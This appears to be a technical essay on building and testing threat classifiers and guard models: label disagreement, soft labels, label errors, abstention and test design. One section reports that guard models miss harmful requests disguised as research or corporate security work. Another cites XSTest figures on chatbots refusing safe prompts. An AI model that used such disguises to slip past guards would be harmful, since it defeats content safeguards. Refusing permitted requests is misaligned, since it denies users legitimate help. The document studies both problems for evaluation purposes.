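Leonardelli and colleagues also measured F1 separately for test tweets at each level of agreement.

| Training tweets | Number | F1 on unanimous tweets | F1 on four-to-one tweets | F1 on three-to-two tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous and four to one | 1,800 | 0.860 | 0.768 | 0.574 |
| Unanimous | 900 | 0.847 | 0.763 | 0.552 |
| Three to two | 900 | 0.662 | 0.639 | 0.567 |

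They conclude that training data with high or mild agreement works better in all cases, even for classifying disputed tweets. The last column supports this only when a model trained on 1,800 higher-agreement tweets is compared with one trained on 900 disputed tweets. When the training sets were the same size, training on disputed tweets scored higher than training on unanimous ones (0.567 versus 0.552).

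That lead is too small to show that disputed data are better for disputed inputs, but it weakens the claim that they are worse. A fairer test would compare 1,800 disputed tweets with the 1,800 cleaner ones. On the present evidence, disputed tweets are poor training for clear cases and about as useful as unanimous ones for disputed cases. Dropping them makes sense for a service that wants the best average score, but much less sense for one whose serious mistakes occur near the boundary.

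The low scores in the last column are partly due to unreliable test labels. If further votes would overturn 34% of the three-to-two majorities, a classifier that always gave the answer most people would eventually choose would match only about 66% of these labels. Guessing would match about 50%, which leaves only about 16 percentage points in which one training set could outperform another.

The researchers estimate that about 19% of the tweets they gathered would split five annotators four to one, and a rule that demands unanimity would discard all of these. But a classifier trained on these tweets alone was almost as good as one trained on the unanimous tweets. Adding them to the unanimous set raised F1 on disputed tweets from 0.552 to 0.574, though some of that gain may come from having twice as much data.

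These results concern offensiveness, which people can reasonably disagree about. Disputed messages in a threat dataset may include more cases like the overcoat message, where one side is right. The service should have an expert correct those labels instead of dropping the messages or trusting the vote.

### Soft labels

If three of five annotators call a message a threat, the service can train on a soft label of 0.6. The loss for a score *s* is then:

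−[0.6 log *s* + 0.4 log(1 − *s*)]

When three of five annotators label an example "threat" and two label it "harmless", the loss with a soft label is 0.6 times the loss for "threat" plus 0.4 times the loss for "harmless". Training on the soft label therefore has the same effect as training on each of the five votes separately. The loss is lowest when *s*, the predicted probability of "threat", is 0.6. With the majority label, the loss keeps falling until *s* reaches 1.

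The choice between a majority label and a soft label affects how strongly a message influences the model. During training, each message pushes the classifier's raw output, before its conversion into a score, in proportion to the label minus the score. If a message already scores 0.6, a majority label of 1 pushes the output up with a strength of 0.4, while a soft label of 0.6 does not push it. Soft labels therefore remove the likely cause of the harm in Leonardelli and colleagues' experiment, although the experiment did not test them.

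The best-known evidence for training on annotators' disagreement is *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (2019), in which Peterson and colleagues fine-tuned image classifiers on the spread of people's judgements about each photograph. They found that this made the classifiers more robust than training on a single label.

The evidence for text is less direct. *Leveraging Annotator Disagreement for Text Classification* (Xu, Theune and Braun, 2024) compared three ways of predicting how annotators' votes would be distributed. The first fine-tuned BERT on soft labels, the second trained a separate BERT model on each annotator's labels and combined the models' answers, and the third did the same with Llama 2, a larger language model. The measure was cross-entropy, which is lower when the predicted distribution is closer to the real one.

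| Dataset | Soft labels | Combined BERT models | Combined Llama 2 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech (7,000 training tweets) | 0.76 | 0.97 | 1.24 |
| Abuse of chatbots (2,501 training examples) | 0.98 | 0.68 | 0.62 |

Soft labels did best on the larger dataset and worst on the smaller one. The three researchers suggest that the soft-label model overfitted the smaller dataset. The larger dataset did not record which annotator gave which label, so the separate models could not learn any one annotator's habits.

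In the same study, 36 people compared the soft-label model's outputs with those of a model trained on majority labels, using ten texts from each dataset. They generally found the soft-label outputs more reasonable. This suggests that soft labels help a model represent a range of opinion, but it does not show that the model catches more hate speech at a fixed false positive rate.

Soft labels are an easy precaution when the messaging service cannot investigate every dispute. If two of five annotators recognise the overcoat threat, training on the majority label pushes the classifier's score for it towards 0, whereas training on a soft label pushes the score towards 0.4. That is still wrong, but a service with a threshold of 0.3 would catch the message. The method needs several votes per message, though, and three annotators allow only four values.

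### Relabelling under a more detailed definition

Annotators sometimes disagree because the definition doesn't settle the case. Konstantin Berlin and Adam Swanda of Cisco tested a remedy in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*. They gave language models from different companies the same conversations and written definition. When the models disagreed, another step traced the disagreement to the part of the definition that was ambiguous or incomplete and drafted an amendment, which a person could accept, change or reject.

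They compared the resulting long definitions with one-paragraph versions on real ChatGPT conversations. For harassment, the long definition cut disagreement between GPT-5.4 Mini and Claude Opus 4.6 about the user's intent from 22.9 to 0.4 per 1,000 conversations, a 57-fold reduction and the largest in the study. The gains were smaller where the short definition already worked well. For hateful content, for example, disagreement between Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus fell from 2.5 to 1.7 per 1,000.

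People had more trouble than language models applying the long definitions. Berlin and Swanda had three people and three language models label the same 392 test conversations using the same documents. The people were not unanimous on intent to commit nonviolent crime in 30.1% of conversations, compared with 8.4% for the models. The gap was much smaller for harassment, at 4.3% for people and 3.8% for models. The people often chose a single category when several applied. They also labeled messages as harassment because of their wording, without working through the definition's criteria. These messages included death threats against nobody identifiable.

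The figures may exaggerate how much doubt the longer definitions removed. Those definitions have many exclusions, such as fiction with no real target and hostility towards an AI, so fewer conversations count as violations. This gives models fewer chances to disagree per 1,000 conversations, even if they are no better at judging the difficult ones. Some categories had few positive examples, as few as 16 for harassment. The models may also agree because they share a mistake. The experiments measured how consistent the labels were but did not train a classifier on them.

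Even with the long definitions, the three strongest models had 191 disagreements. Berlin and Swanda checked a random sample by hand and found that most were ambiguous. The models had cited different rules from the same document, and a person could choose between those rules only by deciding how suspicious to be of the user. More than 30 of the disagreements involved role-play aimed at real people. A sharper definition can reduce the number of disagreements, but the service still needs a way to handle the rest.

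### A third class for disputed content

A classifier can have a separate label for disputed examples. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes guard models that classify text as safe, unsafe or controversial. "Controversial" covers content whose harmfulness depends on context or on the application's policy. Operators can treat controversial content as unsafe (strict mode) or as safe (loose mode).

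The team had more than 1.19 million training examples, but few that people or models had labelled controversial. It created more of these labels in four steps:

1. Split the training data into two halves.
2. Train two models on the first half, one with a larger share of safe examples and the other with a larger share of unsafe ones. The different mixtures make one model stricter than the other.
3. Have both models label the second half, and mark an example as controversial if they disagree.
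4. Swap the halves and repeat.

The report is inconsistent about which mixture produces the stricter model, but the method works the same either way. The team then used a larger model to correct label errors.

Under this method, an example is "controversial" if a modest change in the training mixture changes how a model classifies it. This may often coincide with human disagreement, but it need not. If both models classify the overcoat threat as safe, it stays "safe", however much the annotators disagreed about it. A message that is clear to people can also become controversial because it is hard for the models to classify.

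The team compared versions of its 4-billion-parameter model with and without the third class. These are F1 scores out of 100:

| Test data | Two classes | Third class, strict mode | Third class, loose mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 71.1 | 66.2 | 80.9 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 70.2 | 67.9 | 80.2 |
| Aegis | 86.1 | 90.9 | 75.3 |
| Average of all seven prompt benchmarks | 85.8 | 85.6 | 85.1 |
| Average of all seven response benchmarks | 82.2 | 83.1 | 81.1 |

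On prompts, neither mode beat the two-class model on average. The benefit came from matching the mode to the benchmark, since ToxicChat and OpenAI Moderation use permissive policies and Aegis uses a strict one. Choosing the better mode for each benchmark, as the team does in its headline averages, would give an average of 89.4 on prompts.

An operator who knows its policy can make that choice too, so the gain is useful in practice. But a two-class model with an adjustable threshold can also be made strict or loose, and might provide much of the same benefit, which the comparison does not test. The messaging service could get a third class more directly by labelling messages "disputed" when its experts disagree, though it would need many such messages to train on.

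### Repeating the examples a model finds doubtful

Some developers give doubtful examples extra weight instead of filtering them out. The two experiments here selected examples by the model's uncertainty and treated the existing labels as correct, so they are only indirect evidence about disagreement between annotators.

Sreedhar and colleagues had a trained guard model judge each example in the WildGuardMix training set four times, with new reasoning each time. The model was right all four times on 85% of the examples. They counted the examples it got right two or three times as difficult, added these to the training set again and fine-tuned the model a second time. Average F1 rose by about 0.5%, to 0.848.

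The selection rule is meant to separate difficult examples from mislabelled ones, whose labels the model would rarely reproduce. If the model has a 50% chance of getting an example right on each attempt, the rule selects that example about 63% of the time. If the chance is 10%, as it might be for the overcoat threat, the rule selects it about 5% of the time. The rule therefore leaves out most mislabelled examples, but also most rare cases that the model consistently gets wrong.

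It is also hard to tell whether the gain came from the difficulty of the repeated examples. The same team trained another model with reasoning for only half of the examples and no repetition of difficult ones, and it scored 0.846 with reasoning and 0.847 without. A second round of fine-tuning on randomly chosen examples would have shown whether extra training alone was enough to produce the gain.

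Reinforcement learning on the difficult examples, with a reward for correct verdicts, made the model worse. In the best attempt, F1 rose by 1% on one set of responses and fell by 1% to 2% on every other benchmark, so the average dropped by 1.1%. Sreedhar and colleagues noticed that models trained this way tended to miss more harmful content.

*Learn Before You Judge* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports larger gains for hateful memes, which often depend on an allusion that connects the picture to its caption. The researchers trained their models in three stages. Each model first learned background knowledge about each meme, then learned to classify memes as hateful or benign. For the last stage, the researchers selected the training memes on which the model's confidence in its answer fell below a threshold. They trained the model only on those memes, to prefer the correct label to the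 wrong one.

On the Hateful Memes Challenge, a public benchmark, the last stage raised weighted F1 by 4.11 points for a 3-billion-parameter model and 1.65 points for a 7-billion-parameter one. Weighted F1 averages the F1 scores of the classes in proportion to their size. The best threshold was 0.8 for the smaller model and 0.6 for the larger. Using every training meme in the last stage often gave worse results than using only the doubtful ones.

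The background knowledge helped more than the work on doubtful memes. Adding it before the classification stage raised weighted F1 by 4.91 points for the smaller model and 6.57 for the larger. For coded threats, this suggests that giving a model the information that a "wooden overcoat" is a coffin may help more than repeating a labelled message that uses the phrase, particularly since a model that is confidently wrong about the message would not select it for the last stage.

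Both teams' rules pick out examples on which the model is undecided, much like those in the ambiguous region in dataset cartography. Repeating these examples is safe only if their labels are right, so the messaging service should have experts check the labels first.

### Leaving doubtful cases to a person

A classifier can also abstain, passing an input to a person when its confidence is below a threshold. Valeriano, Marzagão and colleagues (2025) combined abstention with filtering in *Filtering instances and rejecting predictions to obtain reliable models in healthcare*. They had seven algorithms predict the label of each training case without having trained on it. A case's hardness was one minus the average probability the algorithms gave the correct label. The researchers removed the hardest cases, trained a new model on the rest and let it abstain when its confidence was low.

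One of their tasks was to predict which dengue patients in Brazil would need to go to hospital. They trained the model on 29,920 cases from 2023 and tested it on 14,345 from early 2024. The accuracies below follow from the precision, recall and acceptance rates they report.

| Training data | When the model abstains | Cases answered | Accuracy on those cases | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
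| All cases | Never | 100% | 77% | 86.7% |
| Hardest 10% removed | Never | 100% | 77% | 95.5% |
| All cases | Below 94% confidence | 38% | 88% | 95.5% |
| All cases | Below 82% confidence | 75% | 82% | 92.7% |
| Hardest 10% removed | Below 94% confidence | 84% | 80% | 98.8% |

Filtering raised the model's average confidence by almost nine points without making it more accurate, so far more cases passed the 94% threshold, but only 80% of the answers were right. The effect was similar for requests to see a medical specialist. After the researchers removed the hardest 35% of the training cases, average confidence was 94.9%, and accuracy was about 70%, roughly one point lower than without the filter.

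Valeriano and colleagues prefer combining filtering with abstention because this answers many more cases than abstention alone at the same threshold. But the unfiltered model can also answer more cases at a lower threshold. Interpolating between its results at 75% and 100% of cases suggests it would be about 81% accurate when answering 84% of them, which is as good as the filtered model. Filtering seems to have changed what the confidence scores meant without improving the choice of cases to refer. Valeriano and colleagues also warn that filtering can discard rare cases with clinical value.

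The messaging service should therefore keep correctly labelled hard messages in its training set if it plans to send doubtful messages to reviewers. It should also set the referral threshold using a sample labelled by experts, since a score of 0.94 may not mean that the classifier is right 94% of the time.

Staff time limits how many messages the service can refer to reviewers. If it carries a million messages a day and the classifier abstains on 0.5% of them, reviewers have 5,000 to read each day. They also need more information than the annotators had, such as the earlier conversation and any complaint from the recipient. Without it, they are likely to disagree about the referee message just as the annotators did. The reviewers' decisions can then provide labels for messages near the boundary, where the training set needs them.

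Abstention does not help with an overcoat threat that scores 0.04. A reviewer will see it only if someone complains or the service also checks a random sample of unflagged messages.

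## Testing on boundary cases and unfamiliar inputs

A classifier can get much worse at boundary cases while its average score improves. If 5% of the messages in a test set are boundary cases, a 20-point change in accuracy on them changes overall accuracy by only one point. Suppose a confidence filter lowers accuracy on boundary cases from 80% to 60% but raises accuracy on all other messages from 97% to 98.5%. Overall accuracy rises by about 0.4 points, so a team that looks only at the average will keep the filter.

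Filtering the test set hides even more of the damage. In the earlier example of 10,000 messages, keeping only unanimous labels cut the share of boundary cases from 10% to 3.5%. If a stricter filter removes every boundary case from the test set, the damage has no effect on the score. The messaging service could do this by accident if it filtered its data before splitting off a test set.

### Scores at each level of agreement

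OffensEval 2020 was a contest to build classifiers for offensive tweets, and most entries scored above 0.90 in F1. Leonardelli and colleagues suspected that the test set contained few difficult tweets. They had five crowdworkers relabel 1,173 of its tweets, then averaged the scores of the 81 entries (out of 85) with an overall F1 above 0.75.

| Votes of the five crowdworkers | Tweets | Average F1 |
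|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 887 | 0.915 |
| Four to one | 173 | 0.817 |
| Three to two | 113 | 0.656 |

Annotators agreed unanimously on three quarters of the tweets, so those tweets dominated the contest's results. Offensive tweets made up 15% of the unanimous group and 52% of the three-to-two group. F1 tends to rise as the rarer class becomes more common, so the difference in class balance probably hides part of the drop in F1.

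However, some of the drop comes from the labels. The crowdworkers' majority differed from the official label on 75 tweets, and about half of these were in the three-to-two group. The two sets of labels therefore conflicted on about a third of that group, and no classifier could have matched both. The systems are also six years old, so their scores don't show how well current models can classify disputed tweets.

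### Guard models on new prompts

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten guard models on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 new ones. Many of the new prompts disguised a harmful request as research or corporate security work. Qwen3Guard-8B was the most accurate on the public prompts, at 91.0%, but its accuracy fell to 33.8% on the new ones. IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B fell by only 6.5 points.

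These gaps are hard to compare because 62% of the public prompts and 93% of the new ones were harmful. A model that allowed everything would score 38% on the public set and 7% on the new one. Recall on the harmful prompts is a fairer measure, and it can be estimated from the accuracies Young reports. The ranges below reflect uncertainty about how many of the ten harmless new prompts each model classified correctly.

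| Guard model | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Recall, public | Recall, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

Qwen3Guard's drop also appears on this measure and far exceeds the margin of error of about eight points for 145 prompts. LlamaGuard's accuracy fell by 26 points, but its recall hardly changed, so the different mix of prompts caused nearly all of that fall.

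Young suggests that the smaller Granite model generalised best because its training data were more diverse, but the study did not examine the training data. A simpler explanation is that this model caught only about half of the harmful public prompts, so its recall had less room to fall. The larger Granite model's recall fell by more than 30 points on the new prompts, to about the same level as the smaller model's.

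It is also unclear why Qwen3Guard did so well on the public prompts. It may have trained on some of them or on similar ones, but Young acknowledges that the results can't prove this. Alternatively, the new prompts may be harder, or their labels may follow a stricter policy than the one Qwen3Guard learned. In one example, someone who claims to work for a vendor asks how to get access to the vendor database. A guard model cannot tell from that message alone whether the claim is true. Only ten of the new prompts were deliberate boundary cases, too few for a useful estimate of recall on such cases.

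### Errors in the test labels

Test labels can be wrong too. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, searched ten widely used datasets for label errors. They used confident learning to flag suspicious labels, then showed each flagged item to five crowdworkers. For the largest datasets, they showed only a sample of the flagged items. They counted a label as wrong if fewer than three of the five workers accepted it.

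By this measure, at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong on average, with rates ranging from 0.15% for handwritten digits to 10% for a collection of quick drawings. The true rates are probably higher because the crowdworkers checked only flagged items. When experts also checked unflagged ImageNet photographs, they found problems with 16% of those labels, which raised the estimate for that dataset from 6% to nearly 20%.

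Random errors in test labels shrink the measured gap between two classifiers to 1 − 2*e* times its true size, where *e* is the error rate, just as errors in validation labels do. If 3.3% of the labels are wrong, a true gap of 15 points is measured as 14, which does little harm. If 20% are wrong, it is measured as 9.

Boundary cases may well have error rates that high. Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026), in *Paved with True Intents*, selected prompts from WildGuardMix that a set of classifiers scored between 0.35 and 0.65. People relabelled 1,275 of them, and their labels matched the originals 72% of the time. If every mismatch were an error in the original labels, a true 15-point gap would be measured as 6.6 points. But the new labels are not fully reliable either. Where several people labelled the same prompt, their agreement was 0.55 on Cohen's kappa, a scale on which 0 is chance-level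 agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

Systematic errors in test labels can reverse a comparison between classifiers. If the labels mark the overcoat threat as harmless, a classifier is marked wrong for catching it and right for missing it. Northcutt and colleagues compared 34 image classifiers on ImageNet photographs whose labels reviewers had corrected. The model that ranked first by the original labels fell to 29th, and the one that ranked last rose to first. Part of this may come from how they selected the photographs. They used ResNet-50 to suggest the corrections, which would favour ResNet-50 and similar models, and the new leader was ResNet-18, a smaller model of the same family. Rankings on the full test set barely changed.

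### Why model failures make a poor test set

A test set built by collecting the examples that existing models get wrong can contain many mislabelled examples as well as difficult ones. *Hard or Mislabeled?* measured this problem using ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs, which people have relabelled twice. All 66 classifiers in one group failed on 1,892 of the photographs. Among those with a clear verdict from the relabelling, 61% had a wrong label, compared with 11.1% of all the photographs. Only 11% were suitable for a test of difficulty, meaning correctly labelled photographs of a single object that every model misidentified.

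The same work collected 5,735 photographs that at least 50 of the 66 classifiers got wrong, and tested 36 other models on them. These models were 22% accurate on the full set and 44% accurate on the 444 photographs that both relabellings confirmed as showing only the labelled class. The confirmed photographs were still difficult, but much of the original difficulty had come from bad labels and photographs of several objects.

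Rechecking only a classifier's failures is not enough. *HaloGuard 1.0* reports a review of 1,420 failures by its own guard models. The reviewers judged the benchmark label wrong for 77% of the apparent misses but only 3% of the apparent false alarms. Correcting those labels raised the smaller model's F1 from 0.909 to 0.953. However, any review that covers only cases where the model and the benchmark disagree will miss the mistakes they share, so it can hardly lower the score.

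*Hard or Mislabeled?* shows how much correcting a test's labels can change a model's score. On the ImageNet photographs in a benchmark called ImageNet-Hard, accepting the correct answers as well as the original ones raised the best model's accuracy by 8 points. Accepting only the correct answers raised it by 1 point, because the model lost credit for 13% of the answers previously counted as right.

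The verdicts also depend on the reviewers' definition. Unlike the HaloGuard developers, *GLiGuard* (2026) attributes a notable share of its guard model's false alarms to doubtful benchmark labels, including on prompts about covert poisoning. *CourtGuard* attributes many of its conflicts with another benchmark to policy differences and borderline cases. The messaging service should therefore have experts relabel its whole boundary set under its own definition, as in the audit of its training labels.

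For a larger test set, experts can concentrate on disputed items. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) accepted the labels for 20,133 examples on which three language models agreed and sent the other 12,327 to human experts. The experts should also check a sample of the unanimous items, as in the earlier audit.

Some items will still have no agreed answer. Northcutt and colleagues left such items out when they calculated corrected accuracy. The service should keep them in a separate set and report what share the classifier flags and what share it refers to a person. This would show how the classifier treats messages like the referee remark without counting either decision as an error.

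### Four test sets and matched pairs

The service needs at least four test sets:

| Test set | Contents | Where to find examples |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | Plain threats and routine messages | Random samples of each class |
| Boundary | Jokes, conditional threats and vague warnings | Disputed messages, appeals and matched pairs |
| Rare | Slang, allusions and other unusual wording | Complaints and people who know particular communities |
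| Out-of-distribution | Kinds of message missing from the training data | Whole kinds withheld on purpose, such as voice transcripts |

Experts should assign messages to these sets before anyone runs the classifier. A rare message that is also a boundary case can be marked as both. Near-copies of a message should all go in the training data or all in the test data. If one "wooden overcoat" threat is in the training data and another is in the rare set, the test measures whether the classifier has learned that phrase. This is useful to know, but it isn't evidence of how the classifier handles other slang.

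Each set needs harmless messages as well as threats. The best-known test built this way is *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023), which checks whether chatbots refuse safe requests. It has 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, 25 for each of ten kinds of resemblance, including words with two meanings, figures of speech, and violence in video games. It also has 200 unsafe counterparts, created by making small edits to the safe prompts. One pair contrasts killing a Python process, which means stopping a computer program, with killing a person.

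The results show that a test needs both safe and unsafe prompts, because a model that rarely refuses anything will look good on safe prompts alone. The original version of Llama 2, with its standard instructions, fully refused 38% of the safe prompts, including 24 of the 25 about safe contexts such as games. An early Mistral model fully refused only 0.8% of the safe prompts, but it also complied with even the most unsafe ones.

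The service can also count the pairs in which a classifier labels both messages correctly. A classifier that flags every message containing "kill" would get half of the messages right in pairs like "I'll kill you if you spoil the ending" and "I'll kill you if you testify", but none of the pairs.

Röttger and colleagues warn that their unsafe prompts mainly check the results on the safe ones and are not a full test of safety. Every prompt is a single English sentence, and developers now generate similar pairs for training, so a high score may partly reflect familiarity with the format. Later tests use language models to write more examples. *Membrane* (2026) describes how OR-Bench, a larger test of unnecessary refusals, does this, and uses the same approach to write harmless counterparts for harmful requests. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) keeps the named event or institution the same in both prompts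 and changes only the request, from a factual explanation to advocacy or persuasion, so a classifier can't use the topic as a shortcut. The service should write its own pairs in the same way and have experts check both labels in each pair.

### How many test items

Power is the probability that a test will detect a real difference of a given size. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, describe 80% as a common minimum. If two classifiers have recalls of *p*₁ and *p*₂, with an average of *p̄*, the number of threats needed to test each classifier on a separate sample is about:

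*n* = [1.96√(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

The value 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level, and 0.84 to 80% power. For each classifier, the service needs about 356 threats to distinguish 60% recall from 70%, and about 1,470 to distinguish 60% from 65%. It needs this many within each group it wants to compare, such as rare threats. The 243 threats in Chen and colleagues' dataset would be too few for either comparison.

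Small tests also exaggerate the differences they detect. With 100 threats per classifier, the service has only about a one in three chance of detecting the difference between 60% and 70%. The observed gap must exceed 13 points to be significant, so any significant result overstates the true gap of 10 points.

Running both classifiers on the same threats usually reduces the number of threats needed. Card and colleagues recommend McNemar's test, which uses only the items that only one classifier gets right. If two classifiers with recalls of 60% and 70% are both right or both wrong on 80% of the threats, about 155 threats are enough to detect the difference. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also favours paired comparisons, because they cancel noise that affects both systems, and recommends reporting a confidence interval for the difference.

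Measuring false alarms requires more test items because they are rarer. According to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), detecting a fall in a model's rate of harmful answers from 1% to 0.5% takes about 4,670 prompts per model. The same arithmetic applies to a classifier's false positive rate. XSTest's 250 safe prompts give only about a 15% chance of detecting the same fall.

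The service also needs many harmless messages to set its threshold. If it chooses a threshold that flags 5 of 500 harmless messages, the true false positive rate could be from about 0.3% to 2.3%. With 100 flagged out of 10,000, the range is about 0.8% to 1.2%. The service should set the threshold on ordinary harmless traffic, as Feng and colleagues did with familiar safe conversations, and apply that same threshold to all four test sets. It should then report the false positive rate for each set to show whether the classifier catches unfamiliar threats only by flagging everything unfamiliar.

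These calculations compare two finished classifiers. To compare two training sets, the service must also allow for chance differences between training runs, which more test items can't remove. If recall typically varies by two points between runs with different random seeds, five runs per training set give a 95% confidence interval of about ±2.9 points for the difference between their averages.

### Varying noise and diversity separately

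Most of the experiments so far changed label accuracy and diversity together, or changed the amount of data as well. The service can separate the effects with four training sets of equal size, such as 1,000 messages each. Two sets are narrow, with messages of a few common kinds, and two are broad, with messages of every kind in the coverage plan. In each pair, one set has expert labels, and the other has the same messages with errors added to, say, 10% of the labels.

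The share of true threats and the number of training steps should be the same for all four, as in the earlier test of variety. The added errors should follow the pattern that the service's audit found. Five runs on each set make 20 runs in total. Here are some imagined results for recall on the rare set, at a false positive rate of 1%:

| | Expert labels | Labels with errors |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow set | 40% | 35% |
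| Broad set | 65% | 50% |

In this example, greater diversity adds 25 points when the labels are clean and 15 when they are noisy. Cleaner labels add 15 points with the broad set and 5 with the narrow one. Each improvement therefore helps more when combined with the other. Chung and colleagues found a similar pattern in generated text, where correcting the labels helped more when the text was more varied.

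A service that can afford only one improvement should compare the narrow set with expert labels and the broad set with errors. Here the broad set wins by 10 points. The service should make the same comparison on each test set, because the best choice may differ between them:

| Result | What the service should do |
|---|---|
| The broad set with errors wins on hard messages and does about as well on clear ones | Collect more kinds of message before paying for cleaner labels |
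| The narrow set with expert labels wins on every test set | Improve the labels first |
| Each wins on some test sets | Decide which mistakes cost more |
| Label errors make little difference to either set | Stop paying for extra label checks at this error rate |
| Diversity helps only when the labels are clean | Pay for experts to label the unusual messages |
| All four sets do about equally well | Check that the test was large enough, then choose the cheapest set |

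The fifth result takes more data to establish than the others because it depends on a difference between two differences. Estimating this kind of difference takes about twice as many runs or test items as estimating a single difference with the same precision.

Using equal label error rates separates the effect of label accuracy from that of data diversity, but real labels are likely to be less accurate for unusual messages. If the audit finds that 5% of common messages and 20% of unusual ones are mislabeled, the service should also train on a broad set with those error rates before deciding how to spend its budget.

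A further training set can test confidence filtering. The service would filter the broad set with errors, then add new messages that pass the same filter until the set has 1,000 messages again. This complements the earlier comparison with random removal because the filtered set is no longer smaller than the original. If the new classifier does better on clear messages but worse on rare or boundary cases, the filter is removing hard examples that the classifier needs.
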